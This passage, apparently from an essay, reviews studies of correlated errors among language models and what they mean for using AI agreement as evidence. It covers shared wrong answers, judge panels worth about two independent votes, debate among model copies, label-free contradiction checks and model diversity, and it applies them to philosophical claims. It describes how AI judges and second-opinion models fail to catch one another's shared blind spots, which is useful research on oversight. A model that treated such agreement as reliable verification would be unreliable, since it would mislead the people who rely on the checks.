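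Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlation and false agreement for 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on claims from five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

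The formula explains most of this. Roughly half of the false agreement came from p₁p₂, which depends on the models' accuracy and not on how alike they are. The mixed pairs also included some less accurate models. When the researchers corrected for that, the rise disappeared, but the benefit of mixing families was still at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring how two models fail together is therefore a better way to choose a second model than looking at who made them.

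### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

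Some of this overlap would occur even between unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But pairs of models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Progress in AI could therefore make the remaining errors harder to expose. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both accept 8.8% of false claims, so each misses 44% of the other's mistakes. Their successors each accept only 5% of false claims, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The share of false claims that both accept falls to about 4%, but each model now misses 81% of the other's mistakes.

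Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate how likely events were. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The models' figure probably exaggerates how much bias they share, because forecasters can make the same error without reasoning badly. If an event with a 20% chance happens, everyone who forecast 20% is wrong by the same amount.

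In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a sensible choice when nobody knows in advance which model is best, as is the case with philosophical questions.

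At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answer. That conclusion is too generous. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on

1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7%

of the questions. All 15 models missed five questions, including one about when the criminal law's protection of life begins. The researchers attribute that failure to contested legal doctrine, so it isn't clear whether the models or the answer key made the mistake.

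*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found less overlap. It tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, and the correlations between their successes and failures ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The paper treats this as a reason to combine models, since each had some weaknesses of its own. Combining them may work especially well for calculation, because a slip in arithmetic can happen anywhere, while a tempting false belief can lead every model to the same mistake.

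### Why a large panel can be a small one

If two models share many errors, perhaps nine or thirty would do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

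k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people carried roughly twice as much independent information.

The nine AI judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. But "wrong" means that they disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and the judges may occasionally have had the better reading.

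Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a large city. If someone averages N answers from the same model, the mean squared error is

A + B/N

where A comes from the error that all of the model's answers to a question share and B from the variation between them. Averaging shrinks only B/N. In a typical model, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variation in error. Teams of thirty copies reduced the average size of the error by just 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the copies had been independent and unbiased. All 15 models also had a bias in common, because they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

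Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the differences between their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. A reader who saw only the final answers might have mistaken their near-perfect agreement for a sign of accuracy. The models were fairly small, but the reason for the result does not depend on size, since discussion among copies adds no new information about piano tuners.

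The correlation between pairs of models can also hide how often an entire panel fails. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table shows which models are wrong in two different cases:

| Question | Wrong in one case | Wrong in the other case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and any two models are both wrong on exactly one question, so every pair has an error correlation of zero. But only one of the cases includes a question that all three models get wrong.

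Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together, and measures that rate directly. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain.

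The format of the questions made a larger difference. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and for each question at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten (12.7%). The difference fits the arithmetic of the Colombian test, where even random guessers would seldom all miss the same question. The free-response figure is more relevant to philosophy, which doesn't come with a list of options that includes the truth. However, five AI judges marked the free responses, and they may also have made shared mistakes.

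### Contradictions that no answer key has to expose

All these measurements require someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that does not. They put each claim to a model together with its opposite, for example:

Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.
Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.

A model that accepts both "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than A" must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which number is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate at which they agree on something false.

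Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check catches the contradiction. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

More questions of this kind would not help, because someone with only the models' answers could swap the labels "true" and "false" on those four pairs and every answer would still fit. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no check can guarantee a higher minimum from unlabelled answers than this one. When they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Like the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, it catches fewer errors as models become more consistent.

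This resembles a coherent false philosophy, whose claims support each other but do not match the world. An AI that believes only creatures with language have interests will deny that a dog has an interest in avoiding pain, and will accept that it has none. A second AI with the same belief will give the same answers. The parallel is limited because Gorbett and colleagues tested separate, mostly simple claims, while a philosophy makes many connected claims that offer more chances for a contradiction. Its defenders can also notice and repair contradictions, which the models in the experiment had no opportunity to do.

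In another parallel, described in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and all the possible false ones. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give 50%. When the false solutions all followed one consistent wrong rule, the model gave the correct ones 49%, so it did not favour them.

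The models did slightly favor the truth over another consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. These models were tiny by current standards and learned only school mathematics. But the result suggests one way AIs from different developers could acquire the same false philosophy. A mistake that many authors made consistently in the training text might not cancel out the way random mistakes would tend to.

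### What might make AIs more independent

Using models from different developers is the easiest way to look for different blind spots, but the results have been disappointing. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges came from two different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the original nine were worth. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability gave similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than it resembled the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. These similarities could arise because developers use much the same text and similar methods, or because good models find the same questions hard.

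Different training text might work better, but none of these studies compared models deliberately trained on different texts. The evidence that shared text matters is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examined four model families' answers to questions about the history of writing. The models differed in accuracy, but their rates of false positives and false negatives departed from the average in nearly the same pattern, with mean correlations above 0.9. The study notes that competing companies built these models by different methods but all used text from the same web.

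Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated the same broad topics as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people, but the correlation covers only five topics, so it could easily be a coincidence. If it isn't, some of the errors that AIs share are old human errors. People who know the history of those errors may find them easier to recognize, but AIs are less likely to correct them.

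Changing how models reason has given mixed results. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy in a team different instructions, which seemed to improve the team's estimates slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. Shulman's plan to give AIs different rules for forming beliefs would be a much deeper change, and nobody has tested it.

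The best evidence that choosing diverse models can help comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). The researchers collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests and compared them using a file-compression program. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers subtracted the similarity explained by the texts' length and mix of characters, and treated the remainder as a sign of how similarly two models produce text.

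They then picked groups of five models that differed as much as possible by this measure and had each group vote on questions from ten unrelated tests. These groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other, equally capable groups. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning helped less, and apparently only because such models also tended to differ in structure. So two AIs that reach opposite conclusions in different words may still be prone to the same mistakes.

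This gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou think one reason is that current models are too similar. Mixing models also helped slightly in other studies. In Chen's comparison, using three different models of similar quality was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than using three answers from the best one. In the estimation study, teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

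A person may still offer the most independent second opinion available. In LeGris and colleagues' study, people and models found different visual puzzles difficult, and the models' difficulties were more alike. People are slower and usually less knowledgeable, and on subjects such as the moral standing of animals, the models may have learned their mistakes from people. But people have had experiences, such as being in pain before learning to describe it, for which models have only written descriptions.

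### What agreement and disagreement are worth in philosophy

Agreement among AIs is some evidence of truth on questions with known answers. Kohli's judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that one model's consistency across repeated answers also correlated with accuracy, but only weakly. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of a set of hard science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller check suggested that GPT and Claude models shared some of their confident mistakes.

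For a philosophical claim, the formula for false agreement shows what a second AI's approval would be worth if people knew the error rates. Suppose that two AIs each accept every true claim and 20% of false ones, and that a reader gives some claim a 10% chance of being true. When one AI accepts the claim, that chance rises to 36%. If the other AI then accepts it too, the result depends on the correlation between their errors:

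| Correlation between errors | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 36% |

Nobody knows which row applies to philosophy, because every study of correlated errors used questions with an answer key, or a human majority in place of one. Nobody knows whether the 20% is right either. Both numbers could be measured in mathematics or law, but even if they carried over to philosophy, an average correlation could be misleading about a particular belief. Two AIs might err independently on a thousand questions and still share the belief that only creatures with language have interests, because they learned it from the same books. The correlation between their errors on questions about the interests of dogs and babies would then be close to 1.

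Agreement among AIs should count for more when their shared training doesn't explain it well. Suppose developers in 1785 had trained several AIs on the writing of the time and asked them whether the law should punish sex between men. If they had all said yes, they would only have been repeating what nearly every author believed. If they had all independently concluded, as Bentham did, that it should not, their agreement would have been much more surprising and so more informative. It still wouldn't have been decisive, since the developers might have rewarded all the AIs for the same style of argument.

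If two AIs give contradictory answers to a question that has a true answer, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of their error rates or how correlated their errors are. Agreement gives no such certainty, though a disagreement doesn't show which AI is wrong. The exception is a merely verbal dispute. If one AI uses "honest" to mean honesty and another uses it to mean schmonesty, they can contradict each other in words while both are right about what they mean. Discovering this would still be useful, because the hard part of testing for schmonesty is thinking of the possibility in the first place.

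To get this benefit, a reader has to ask the AIs separately and record their answers before they talk to each other. In the estimation study, nearly all the differences between the copies' answers disappeared after three rounds of debate, but the answers didn't become much more accurate. The reader should also ask for verdicts without telling either AI to oppose the other, since an AI will produce objections to a true claim if told to.

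Voting is a poor way to settle the disagreements that remain. If nine AIs accept the theory about language and a tenth rejects it, the nine may amount to about two independent opinions, or only one if they all took the theory from the same source. The tenth may have made a slip, but its reasons take only a few minutes to read, and if the other nine share a blind spot, those reasons may be the only sign of their mistake.
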